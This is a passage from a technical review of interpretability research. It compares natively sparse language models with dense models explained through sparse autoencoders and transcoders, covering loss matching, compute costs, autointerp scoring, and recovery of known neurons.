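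The dense model arguably shouldn't be penalized for the capability lost when the SAE is spliced in, because nobody has to deploy the spliced model. An SAE used only for reading runs alongside the original model and doesn't change its outputs, so users keep all of its capability. Editing doesn't require the loss either, because a researcher who changes one latent can add the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ back, leaving only that latent's contribution different from the original run.

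The argument for counting the autoencoder's error against the dense model is that the explanation covers only the spliced model. In the GPT-4 example, the latents at that layer account for predictions as good as those of a model with a tenth of the compute. The rest of GPT-4's performance depends on information in the unlabelled error term, and an auditor looking for a hidden objective can't rule out that the objective is in that term too. Karvonen similarly wants smaller errors in circuit analysis because a large error term might hide an important signal.

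A study of what users give up for a readable model should match the natively sparse model to the dense model's original loss. A study of how much of a capable model's behaviour the readable units account for should instead match it to the spliced loss, which is measured with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original activations. A study can easily report both losses, since this only requires running the same dense model with and without the reconstruction.

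The second comparison should favour native models only up to a point. A native model has no reconstruction error $\varepsilon$, because its units do the computing, but analysts don't understand all of those units. Some remain polysemantic, and others have descriptions that only roughly fit. It would be unfair to penalise the dense model for everything its latents miss while treating every native neuron as explained. The comparison should also test the written explanations for both models.

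A developer could also deploy the spliced model itself. Karvonen describes earlier work that fine-tuned a language model around a fixed SAE, so that the later layers learned to use the reconstruction. The latents then account for everything the deployed model passes on at that layer. But any remaining loss affects users, and the result differs from the model the analysts set out to explain. It is closer to a natively interpretable model made by converting a dense one.

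### The cost of weight sparsity

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models for both training and inference, even before any analysis.

Much of this inefficiency comes from the hardware. Graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in Tensor Cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100 chip, they perform about 989 trillion half-precision operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The few nonzero entries in a weight-sparse matrix are scattered irregularly, so software can either send full blocks to the Tensor Cores and waste most of the work on zeros, or pick out the nonzero entries and process them on the slower units. Gao and colleagues found that the second approach is faster only when fewer than about 1% of the weights are nonzero. The chips also have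 a special mode for matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring entries are zero, but this at most doubles the speed.

A chip designed for sparse models would help only partly. It would need wiring to carry any weight from memory to any arithmetic circuit, and that wiring would take up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues therefore think models with scattered sparse weights can't match dense ones in hardware efficiency.

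Training also takes extra compute and memory. After each update, the method keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. A weight that is zero now might be among the largest after the next update, so the software computes gradients and the optimizer stores running averages for every weight. The model also starts dense and becomes sparse gradually over the first half of training, and many neurons stop activating during the run. The researchers expect to reduce some of this overhead with better software and ways of reviving dead neurons. The factor of 100 to 1,000 therefore applies to the present method, and these improvements would remove only part of it.

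In a forum post about the work, Gao and colleagues set the goal of building a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. At the current overhead, training such a model would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training an equally capable dense model.

The conversion from the hypothetical example expresses both methods' effects as increases in loss. A 100-fold overhead means that the native model predicts as well as a dense model trained with 1% of the compute. With a reducible loss of 1.0 nat and an exponent of 0.05, this overhead raises the loss by 0.26 nats, and a 1,000-fold overhead raises it by 0.41 nats. A single splice at 0.1 nats raises it much less, but one SAE covers one layer, while weight sparsity applies to the whole network. If splice losses added up, splicing three or four layers would raise the loss about as much as weight sparsity does.

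Splice losses from different layers may not simply add up, since errors in one layer can amplify or cancel errors in another. In the GPT-2 experiment of Yan and colleagues, replacing a single matrix barely changed the loss. When all 48 were replaced, the errors accumulated and the loss reached 3.90, which fine-tuning reduced to 3.44. Comparing a dense model read through one SAE with a fully weight-sparse model therefore unfairly favors the dense model, unless the analyst needs only the layer the SAE covers.

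### The cost of activation sparsity

Activation-sparse models look much cheaper. Korznikov and colleagues fitted the validation loss of their 35 models, which cover seven MLP widths and five levels of sparsity, with

$$L = 1.696\; M^{-0.038}\, K^{-0.015}.$$

$M$ is the number of MLP neurons divided by the width of the residual stream, and $K$ is the number of neurons that may fire on a token. Both exponents are negative, so the loss falls when the MLP gets wider or when more neurons may fire. To keep the loss constant while reducing $K$, the MLP's width has to grow as $K^{-0.015/0.038} \approx K^{-0.4}$. Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 requires an MLP about $8^{0.4} \approx 2.3$ times as wide.

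This factor compares two sparse models. The difference was larger between the main sparse model and the dense model that matched its loss. The sparse model had $M = 32$, eight times the dense model's $M = 4$.

The fit is also too rough for precise matching. For the main sparse model, it predicts a loss of about 1.44, but the measured loss was 1.466. This error of roughly 0.025 nats is more than half the difference of about 0.045 nats that the formula predicts between $K = 64$ and $K = 8$. Because loss depends so weakly on width, the error corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in width. The formula is useful for choosing which models to train, but matching them requires measured losses.

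Greater width helps only as long as the extra neurons activate. At $M = 64$ and $K = 8$, the widest and sparsest model in the grid, 22.9% of the neurons were dead. The whole grid used five-layer models trained on children's stories, so extending the curve to large general-purpose models isn't justified without training intermediate models.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the extra width could be practical, since mixture-of-experts models already widen their MLPs by a factor of 8 to 64 without a proportional rise in compute. The Sparse Transformer can't directly avoid the extra compute in the same way, because it computes a score for every neuron before discarding all but eight, while a mixture of experts first chooses a few groups of neurons and computes only those. The Sparse Transformer would also need to choose groups first, which could change what each neuron learns.

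A Backpack model's sense vectors use parameters, so at equal parameter counts its transformer must be smaller than the standard model's. Guide Labs reports that capability and interpretability rise together in its models, but those models could still be much less capable than dense models trained with the same compute. A model that always needed ten times the compute of a dense one would also improve with more compute. To measure the gap, someone, preferably outside the company, would have to train a dense model on the same data with the same compute.

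### Matching whole curves

A single matched pair can mislead because each method has settings that trade capability for readability. In weight-sparse models, setting more weights to zero improves readability but reduces capability, while widening the model with the same number of nonzero weights improved both. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Dense models involve similar choices. Yan and colleagues got smaller circuits from a sparser version of their decomposition, with a modest increase in loss. The difference between the same two methods can therefore look small or large depending on which settings a study picks. The 16-fold difference in circuit size between a weight-sparse and a dense model, for instance, comes from a single matched pair.

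A better design compares curves, so researchers would train dense models of several sizes and natively sparse models of several widths and sparsities, all on the same text with the same tokenizer. For each dense model, they would train SAEs with different numbers of total and active latents, using the same finetuning step for all of them. Existing SAEs can supply part of this. McDougall and colleagues provide SAEs for selected layers of each Gemma 3 model, with roughly 16,000 to one million latents, of which about 10, 50 or 150 are active.

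The researchers would then plot one interpretability measure, fixed in advance, against loss. The native models give one curve, and the dense models give two, one at the original loss and one at the spliced loss. If the native curve is better than both at every loss the arms share, the native models' advantage doesn't depend on which loss is used for the dense models. If it is better only than the curve at spliced loss, the advantage depends on using that loss. If the curves cross, the better route depends on how capable the model has to be. If the arms share no range of losses, the experiment can't compare them at matched capability, and extending a fitted curve doesn't solve this.

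If a test needs only one pair of models, such as a circuit comparison that takes days of analyst time, researchers can choose the pair from the overlapping range. Yan and colleagues generally compared circuits only when the models' losses before pruning differed by at most 0.001 nats. In the hypothetical example, a difference of 0.001 nats corresponds to about 2% of the training compute, and 0.01 nats to about 18%. Random variation between training runs may well exceed 0.001 nats, so training several seeds per model is more useful than matching two runs very closely.

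The plot should come with the quantities that the match leaves unequal: total and nonzero parameters, and compute for training and inference. The dense model's totals should include the SAE. Its encoder multiplies each activation vector by a matrix with one row per latent. With a residual stream of 2,000 numbers and a million latents, this takes two billion multiplications per token, about as many as running a language model with two billion parameters. The SAE adds to the compute for serving users if it monitors every conversation, but not if researchers only use it to study the model offline.

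### Checks on tokens and skills

Two models with the same average loss can be good at different things. Comparing their losses on each token of the same text can reveal this. Gao and colleagues compared weight-sparse and dense models this way and found that their losses were strongly correlated, about as strongly as those of dense models trained from different seeds. At least in Python code, largely the same tokens were hard to predict for both kinds of model.

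A high correlation can still hide a missing skill, because a skill may affect only a few tokens. Comparing losses within groups of tokens, such as rare words, closing brackets and names copied from earlier in the text, helps to detect this. Spliced models have the same problem, since an average KL divergence of 0.1 nats could come from a slight shift on every token, or from a shift of 10 nats on one token in a hundred and none on the others. The second case matters more to an analyst interested in rare behaviour. It is a realistic possibility, because SAEs mostly recovered the common features and missed the rare ones in the synthetic test described earlier.

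To match skills, researchers can run the sparse model, the dense model, and the dense model with the autoencoder spliced in on each task, and match task loss as well as overall loss. Gao and colleagues did part of this by pruning every circuit to the same task loss, 0.15. The tasks should include altered inputs, because models with equal scores on ordinary examples may fail on different inputs. Very long lists, for example, broke bracket counting in both the weight-sparse model and similarly capable dense models. If only one arm of the comparison has a skill, the other has no working mechanism to explain, so the task should count as a difference in capability and be excluded from the interpretability score.

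## How readable single units are in loss-matched models

Once two models have the same loss, researchers can take single units from each and check whether a short description is enough to predict when each one fires. People can do this by hand for a few dozen units, but even a small model has tens of thousands of neurons, so most studies rely on autointerp, in which language models write and test the descriptions.

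### How autointerp scoring works

Researchers run the model on a large body of text and collect passages where the unit fires, usually those where it fires most strongly. They show these passages to a language model and ask for a short description, such as "positive adjectives". A language model then uses the description to predict where the unit fires in new passages. The score measures how well these predictions match the unit's real activations.

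*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) scored each description of a unit by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced five cheaper scoring methods. Many pipelines now ask a judge model yes-or-no questions, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025). In detection scoring, the judge decides whether the unit fires anywhere in a sentence. In fuzzing, it decides whether the unit fires on highlighted words, so a description that only gets the topic right is less likely to pass. The 2025 paper tested each latent on 50 sentences where it fired, spread evenly from weak to strong activations, and 50 where it didn't. Describing and scoring 540 latents cost about $50,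 of which $45 was for scoring.

### What a high score can miss

A description written from a unit's strongest activations may not fit its weaker ones. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) sorted latents into five groups by accuracy. In the best group, accuracy stayed high from the strongest activations to the weakest, while in the others it fell more sharply. A test that uses mostly strong activations therefore overstates how readable the latents in those other groups are.

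Scores also depend on the mix of passages. Tests often use equal numbers of passages where the unit is active and where it is silent, but in ordinary text a sparse unit is silent almost all the time. Suppose a neuron fires on one token in a thousand, and its description fits all of these tokens but also 1% of the others. On a balanced test of single tokens, the description would score about 99.5%. In ordinary text, the neuron would be silent on about ten of every eleven tokens that fit the description.

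The opposite error is low feature sensitivity, where a unit often fails to fire on texts similar to those it does fire on. A latent might fire only on harmful requests and still miss half of them. Someone who reads only the passages where it fires wouldn't notice the misses.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often a latent fires on texts similar to those that activate it. They didn't use written descriptions of the latents, so that they wouldn't mistake a bad description for a bad latent. Instead, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages on which a latent fired, asked for ten similar texts, and counted how many made the latent fire. In an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents they tested had autointerp scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.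 The new texts seem to have been a fair test, because in a blinded check annotators rated 79% of those that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

Low sensitivity therefore affected about 6% of the latents that looked most readable. The share could be higher among latents in general, because the researchers excluded about 79% of their sample: latents that were rare or stopped firing on shortened passages. Average sensitivity also fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. One known cause is absorption, where, for example, a latent for mathematics doesn't fire on algebra because a narrower algebra latent fires instead. Since wider SAEs tend to get better autointerp scores, choosing the SAE with the best score may mean getting less sensitive latents.

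Natively sparse neurons could have the same problem. If only eight neurons in a layer can fire, the neuron with the ninth-highest activation outputs zero even if the text fits its description well. Researchers who compare the two approaches should measure sensitivity in both.

Most autointerp scores also don't measure the effects of a unit firing. Paulo and colleagues included intervention scoring, which changes a unit and evaluates how interpretable the effects are. It explained some latents that the existing methods missed.

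### SoLU and hidden features

Weak activations caused trouble in an early attempt to build a readable model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in the MLP with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. SoLU multiplies each neuron's activation by its softmax share, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A signal spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size, which encourages the model to put each feature on one neuron.

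By itself, SoLU made models perform like standard ones 30–50% smaller. The researchers then added LayerNorm, which rescales the layer's output, and this brought the loss back to within about 0.01 nats of the standard models' in most cases. The resulting pairs of closely matched models had up to 50 billion parameters. In a blinded test, the researchers spent one or two minutes on each neuron and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons were interpretable with SoLU, compared with about 35% in the standard models. The gain was smaller in the largest models, which had 64 layers, where the share rose from 33% to 42%.

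LayerNorm may have undone part of the gain from SoLU, which may have hidden some polysemantic behaviour instead of removing it. When SoLU shrinks a signal spread over many neurons, LayerNorm can enlarge it again, so features that don't line up with neurons can still pass through as small activations. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Unrelated examples were much more common among the weak activations after LayerNorm than before it, although this check was informal and unblinded. Elhage and colleagues later added a warning that judging neurons by their strongest activations is probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models.

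### Neurons in the Sparse Transformer

The Sparse Transformer blocks this route inside the MLP by setting all but the eight strongest neurons to exactly zero for each token. Each of its five MLPs has 8,192 neurons, so a neuron fires on average on about one token in a thousand. The residual stream has 256 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues trained the model on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories that GPT-4 generated, and every 1,000 training steps they reset neurons that had almost stopped firing.

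The test covered 100 randomly chosen neurons. GPT-4o-mini described each one from its strongest activations and then used the description to classify 20 new passages, ten on which the neuron fired and ten on which it didn't. The score is the average accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per MLP | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
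| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, eight neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Extra width alone explains little of the sparse model's lead. Korznikov and colleagues report that the sparse model scores 43% higher than the loss-matched dense model. That figure understates the lead because both scores include the 0.5 that guessing would give. With that 0.5 subtracted, the sparse model scores 0.366 and the dense model 0.105, a ratio of about 3.5.

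An average of 0.866 would also result if 73% of the neurons had perfect descriptions and the rest had useless ones, so it doesn't show that every neuron is fairly readable. For the loss-matched dense model, the corresponding share would be 21%.

The test also gave more weight to strong activations, because the researchers sampled active passages in proportion to activation strength. They looked at weaker activations separately, when they labelled 20 random neurons of the sparse model by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story. But the published activations show that at least one label fits mainly the strongest firings. The researchers describe neuron 3501 in the fourth layer as firing on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:". At about half its maximum strength, it fires on "a" in "something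 strange - a broken wheel" and on "day" in "Earlier that day". At about a tenth, it fires on words such as "that", "it" and "in". Several of these passages also involve something strange or special, so the neuron isn't firing at random, but its label would miss many of the weaker activations.

### The missing SAE score

Korznikov and colleagues did not score an SAE on a dense model, so their results don't show which approach gives more readable units. An autointerp score for SAE latents on the loss-matched dense model would settle the question.

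An SAE on the dense model should be easy to train, because the researchers released all their models and the models are small. With 8,192 latents, eight of them active at a time, it would match the sparse MLP's width and sparsity. It would also make the comparison fairer, because dense neurons can fire on any number of tokens, and a unit that fires on many kinds of text is probably harder to describe in a sentence than one that fires rarely.

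If the SAE latents scored about 0.87, the sparse model would lose its advantage on this measure, though its neurons would still have no reconstruction error. If the latents scored about 0.6, training the model to be sparse would have produced readable units that the SAE couldn't extract afterwards. Either result would need the random controls described earlier.

Researchers can avoid written descriptions in domains where they know what the units should represent. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) used chess, where units can be checked against the board position. It introduced MoE-X, a model that uses two of its eight experts at a time, and measured how well the board could be reconstructed from the units. MoE-X scored 0.84, the best of the architectures compared. Other researchers had developed this kind of test for SAEs, so it could directly compare SAEs with models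 built to be interpretable, but a good score on chess wouldn't show that units in a general language model are readable.

### Explaining single weights

Weight-sparse models have few enough connections that researchers can try to explain weights one at a time. Circuit studies examine what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether a short rule can predict when a weight matters across the whole training distribution.

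They set one weight in an MLP to zero, run the model on a body of text, and measure how much its prediction changes at each token. Gemini 3 Flash reads the most affected passages and writes candidate rules, 100 per weight by default, as short Python functions. One rule is true on the tokens "import" and "from", for example. To test a rule $f$, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where the rule is true and measure the loss $L_f$. With $L_0$ for the original loss and $L_\varnothing$ for the loss when the weight is missing everywhere,

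$$\mathrm{recovery}(f) = \frac{L_\varnothing - L_f}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

They also run the reverse test, keeping the weight only where the rule is false. The rule's score is

$$\min\big(\mathrm{recovery}(f),\; 1 - \mathrm{recovery}(\text{not } f)\big).$$

A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and is true on no more than half of the tokens. The second condition excludes rules that score well because they are true on almost every token. A random rule that is true on a fraction $p$ of tokens would score about $p$, so under this condition it would normally score below 0.5.

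The best of 100 rules may still fit one text by luck, so the researchers tested that rule on new text. In the strictest version of this test, they used ten new samples and required the average score to pass reliably. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
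| Weight-sparse, SimpleStories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, SimpleStories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia 70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The Python model comes from Gao and colleagues. Drori trained the SimpleStories pair for *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. This pair gives the fairest comparison, 9.6% against 1.5%, because the two models have the same architecture and were trained on the same text. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't report the dense model's loss, and it probably predicts better than the sparse model because it has no sparsity constraint, so the pair can't be treated as loss-matched.

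Published summaries of the study give higher figures. The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports the rates on one new sample, which are 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The longer paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns.

The percentages also depend on which language model writes the rules and on what the rules can refer to. Using other language models to write the rules changed the percentages by up to about 30 points, although the four models being compared stayed in the same order. For one weight involved in closing quotation marks, the best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98, while one that could refer to tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83. Rules of this kind can't easily express meanings, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so some weights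 that failed may still have a simple explanation.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count zero weights as trivially interpretable and conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models can be explained. In a model with 99% zeros, that would be true even if nobody could explain any of the nonzero weights, so the rates for nonzero weights are more informative.

A neuron's input weights can reveal details that its label leaves out. One neuron in the sparse SimpleStories model seems to detect speech verbs such as "whispered". The researchers examined 20 of its 86 nonzero input weights. Six had rules for speech verbs, while three had rules for words such as "thought" and "believed" and lowered the neuron's activation. Seven responded to punctuation. Some of the 20 rules scored too low to pass, so this account of the neuron is partial.

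The study did not include SAEs or transcoders. A transcoder's closest equivalent to a weight is the connection between two latents, which researchers could test the same way, by removing one connection at a time.

### From readable units to an explained computation

Even if every unit had a good description, the model's computation could remain unexplained. The Sparse Transformer uses up to eight MLP neurons in each of its five layers, or up to 40 per token. If a reader could predict each activation with 95% accuracy, and the errors were independent, all 40 predictions would be right on only 13% of tokens. The descriptions also leave out the attention heads and the residual stream, which the sparsity constraint doesn't cover.

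Separate descriptions of units also don't explain how the units work together. A later neuron might fire only when two earlier neurons both fire, or when either one does, and accurate labels for the earlier neurons would be the same in both cases. The rules for single weights have a similar limit, since they predict when a weight matters but not what it computes.

Elhage and colleagues point out that a model like GPT-3 has millions of neurons, so even correct labels for all of them wouldn't give a person an overall picture of how the model works.

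## Whether post-hoc methods recover units that are already known

A latent can have a clear meaning without being one of the parts a model computes with, so readability scores can't establish whether an SAE has found those parts. To test this more directly, researchers take a model whose units they know by construction, train an SAE or transcoder on it without using that knowledge, and measure how many of the units appear among the latents. Earlier tests mostly used artificial activations or toy tasks, but a natively sparse language model makes the test possible on ordinary text.

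### Measuring recovery

Each MLP neuron in the Sparse Transformer has two vectors. Its key determines which inputs activate it, and its value is the vector it adds to the residual stream. If $S$ is the set of neurons that fire on a token, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad |S| \le 8,$$

where $v_i$ is the value vector of neuron $i$ and $a_i$ is its activation. An SAE assumes that activations are sums of this kind, and here the assumption holds exactly. The correct answer is the list of the layer's 8,192 value vectors.

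Korznikov and colleagues score recovery with mean-max cosine similarity. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. For each true vector $u_i$, the researchers find the most similar learned vector $r_j$, and then average over the $N$ true vectors:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, r_j).$$

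Suppose the true vectors are the three axes, $u_1 = (1,0,0)$, $u_2 = (0,1,0)$ and $u_3 = (0,0,1)$, and an SAE learns $r_1 = (1,0,0)$, $r_2 = (0,\,0.8,\,0.6)$ and $r_3 = (0,\,0.6,\,-0.8)$.

| | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $u_2$ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| $u_3$ | 0 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.6 |

The score is (1 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.8, although the SAE found only one of the three vectors. The blend $r_2$ counts twice, and $r_3$ doesn't affect the score. Extra latents can never lower the score, so a fair comparison gives each tool the same number of latents. Random guessing would also score above zero, at about 0.24 for 8,192 random directions in the Sparse Transformer's 256 dimensions.

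### Recovering the Sparse Transformer's neurons

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer of their main model. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active at a time, the same width and sparsity as the layer. The SAE reconstructed the layer's output, while the transcoder predicted that output from the layer's input.

The transcoder's output vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.709 (an angle of about 45 degrees) with the true value vectors, compared with 0.465 (about 62 degrees) for the SAE's decoder vectors. The transcoder's input vectors matched the true keys less closely, at 0.564. Its normalised reconstruction error was 0.010, lower than the SAE's 0.038.

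The researchers repeated the test with other sparsity settings, using three seeds for each. The last row shows Matryoshka training, which requires the first latents in the dictionary to reconstruct the output by themselves before later latents add detail.

| Setting | Transcoder similarity | SAE similarity | Transcoder error | SAE error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.709 | 0.464 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
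| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 | 0.024 | 0.068 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.701 | 0.411 | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 | 0.365 | 0.036 | 0.053 |

The average similarity scores varied by no more than about 0.0002 between seeds, but different runs could have reached the same average with different latents.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the SAE does worse than the transcoder because its input already contains the output it has to produce, so it can reconstruct that output from convenient directions that the layer doesn't use. A transcoder, by contrast, has to reproduce the layer's behaviour.

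The tools' architectures may also explain part of the gap. An SAE encoder has to identify which eight of 8,192 vectors were added together, using a single linear step on 256 numbers, and no such encoder may be able to do this reliably. A near-perfect transcoder exists because the layer itself selects neurons with a linear step followed by a TopK gate. The variants in the table were meant to test whether this match between the transcoder and the layer explains the result. But they all still score latents linearly and keep the largest scores, so the transcoder retained much of its advantage.

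Even so, the transcoder didn't learn to copy the layer, though it could have. Training one layer to imitate another seems to recover the original neurons only partly, even without a sparsity constraint. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained an MLP to imitate one in Gemma 3 4B, using the same architecture and number of neurons. The imitation left only 2.3% of the output's variance unexplained, yet just 72.6% of the original neurons had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7. Neurons that activated more strongly were more likely to have one.

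The relative scale of the input dimensions can also affect recovery. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, generated activations from 16 known directions and stretched some dimensions up to 100 times more than others. On a one-to-one version of the similarity measure, SAEs scored 0.50 when trained on the stretched data and 0.84 when trained after the researchers undid the stretching. When the factors had been generated in the stretched space, undoing the stretching hurt recovery. Scaling probably didn't limit the SAE in the Sparse Transformer, since that SAE was trained in the space where the layer adds its value vectors, but it could affect tests where the right space is unknown.

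### Known units compressed into a dense layer

The Sparse Transformer's known units are its own neurons, but features in a dense model may be spread across many neurons. Korznikov and colleagues reproduced this situation under controlled conditions in the distillation experiment mentioned earlier, where they trained a dense MLP of 1,024 neurons to imitate the 8,192-neuron sparse layer. The MLP matched the layer well but not exactly, with a normalised error of 0.078.

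Each sparse neuron was traced into the dense layer by averaging every dense neuron's activation over the tokens on which the sparse neuron fired, then scaling these averages to sum to one. For a typical sparse neuron, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total. The sparse layer has eight times as many neurons, so each dense neuron should be linked to about 20 × 8 = 160 sparse neurons on average, which is consistent with the earlier figure of about 150.

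The mixing had some structure that a tool for separating the mixture could use. Sparse neurons that often fired together tended to share dense neurons. The researchers also predicted each dense neuron's weights by averaging the weights of the sparse neurons it mixed. These predictions had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the real weights, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled baseline.

A useful next experiment would be to train an SAE and a transcoder on the dense copy and score them against the 8,192 sparse neurons. This would be closer to analysing a real dense model than recovering neurons from the sparse layer itself. But the copy computes with its own 1,024 neurons, so a tool could score well by recovering the features the copy learned to imitate, without describing how the copy produces them.

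### Transcoder latents that match neurons

Nobody has a list of the true features of an ordinary dense model, but its neurons' weights are available. Shabalin and Piotrowski used these weights as a reference for 13 public transcoders on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

These models have gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is a product, $a = \sigma(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The activation is strongly positive mainly for inputs along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ and strongly negative mainly for inputs along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$. The researchers therefore treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They called a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above a threshold (0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis) with those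 of the same neuron.

Neuron features are a minority of latents but fire often. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, they made up 5.9% of latents and 57.9% of latent activity at the 0.6 threshold. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. Averaged over the second half of each model at the 0.7 threshold, their share of activity ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded half in seven of the 13 transcoders. Their share was usually smaller in early layers.

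Neuron features were also much more likely than other latents to recur when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different seed. In a TopK transcoder with about 262,000 latents on Gemma 3 4B, 12,600 of the 14,200 neuron features (89%) recurred, compared with only about 3% of the other latents. Widening the dictionary to a million latents raised the number of recurring latents only slightly, from 20,400 to 22,000. Both counts are close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer if each is counted once per sign.

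JumpReLU transcoders, in which each latent fires only above a learned threshold, gave a different result. At the same width, 67,000 latents recurred, but only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 latents therefore recurred without matching any neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain them. This weakens their broader claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP.

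#### The Jacobian test

A transcoder can predict a layer's output without responding to changes in the input as the layer does. To test for this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. For a transcoder, it is the sum

$$J = \sum_{f \text{ active}} d_f\, e_f^{\top},$$

where $e_f$ and $d_f$ are the encoder and decoder vectors of latent $f$. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between this matrix and the MLP's own Jacobian.

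On Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored about the same, while the remaining latents scored about 0.05. Keeping only the most active neurons matched or beat the full transcoder in later layers.

This is evidence that non-neuron latents don't reproduce the layer's local behaviour, but the test favours neurons. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, so a latent that copies a neuron copies one of those terms, while a latent for a pattern spread over many neurons has no single term to match. The test also covers only very small changes to the input, not the larger edits that researchers use in steering.

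#### Pruned neurons as a replacement

Shabalin and Piotrowski's pruned MLPs, which keep only the most active neurons, matched Gemma 3 4B's predictions better than transcoders did, despite a higher reconstruction error. Without their trained linear map, the pruned MLPs had high KL divergence and a reconstruction error larger than the variance of the output. Adding more trained terms reduced the reconstruction error but didn't improve KL divergence. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's predictions.

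They used a sorting test to reach the finding mentioned at the start, that neurons are about as readable as transcoder latents at their strongest activations but less readable across the whole range. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten excerpts on which one unit fired and ten on which another fired, then asked it which unit a further excerpt came from.

In one example, a transcoder separated a meaning that individual neurons mix with others. The Russian word for "red" activates three neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. One also fires on "transparent", another on colour words generally, and the third on similar-sounding words such as "teddy". The transcoder had latents whose strongest activations were all on "red". One of these latents did not correspond to any single neuron, but a weighted sum of four neurons reproduced its decoder vector with a similarity of 0.85.

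#### Latents for arithmetic

Earlier experiments had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Zeroing those neurons cut accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the 87 transcoder latents that write to the same part of the residual stream as these neurons. Of these latents, 63 closely matched one of the neurons and 24 matched less well.

Removing all 87 latents' contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, so together the latents captured most of the mechanism. Removing only the 63 close matches left accuracy at 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. But removing the 24 along with the close matches lowered accuracy by a further 45 percentage points. This suggests that the 24 carry a redundant part of the computation, which judging latents only by their similarity to neurons would have missed, although Shabalin and Piotrowski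 regard them as artefacts of incomplete training.

### When low recovery counts against an SAE

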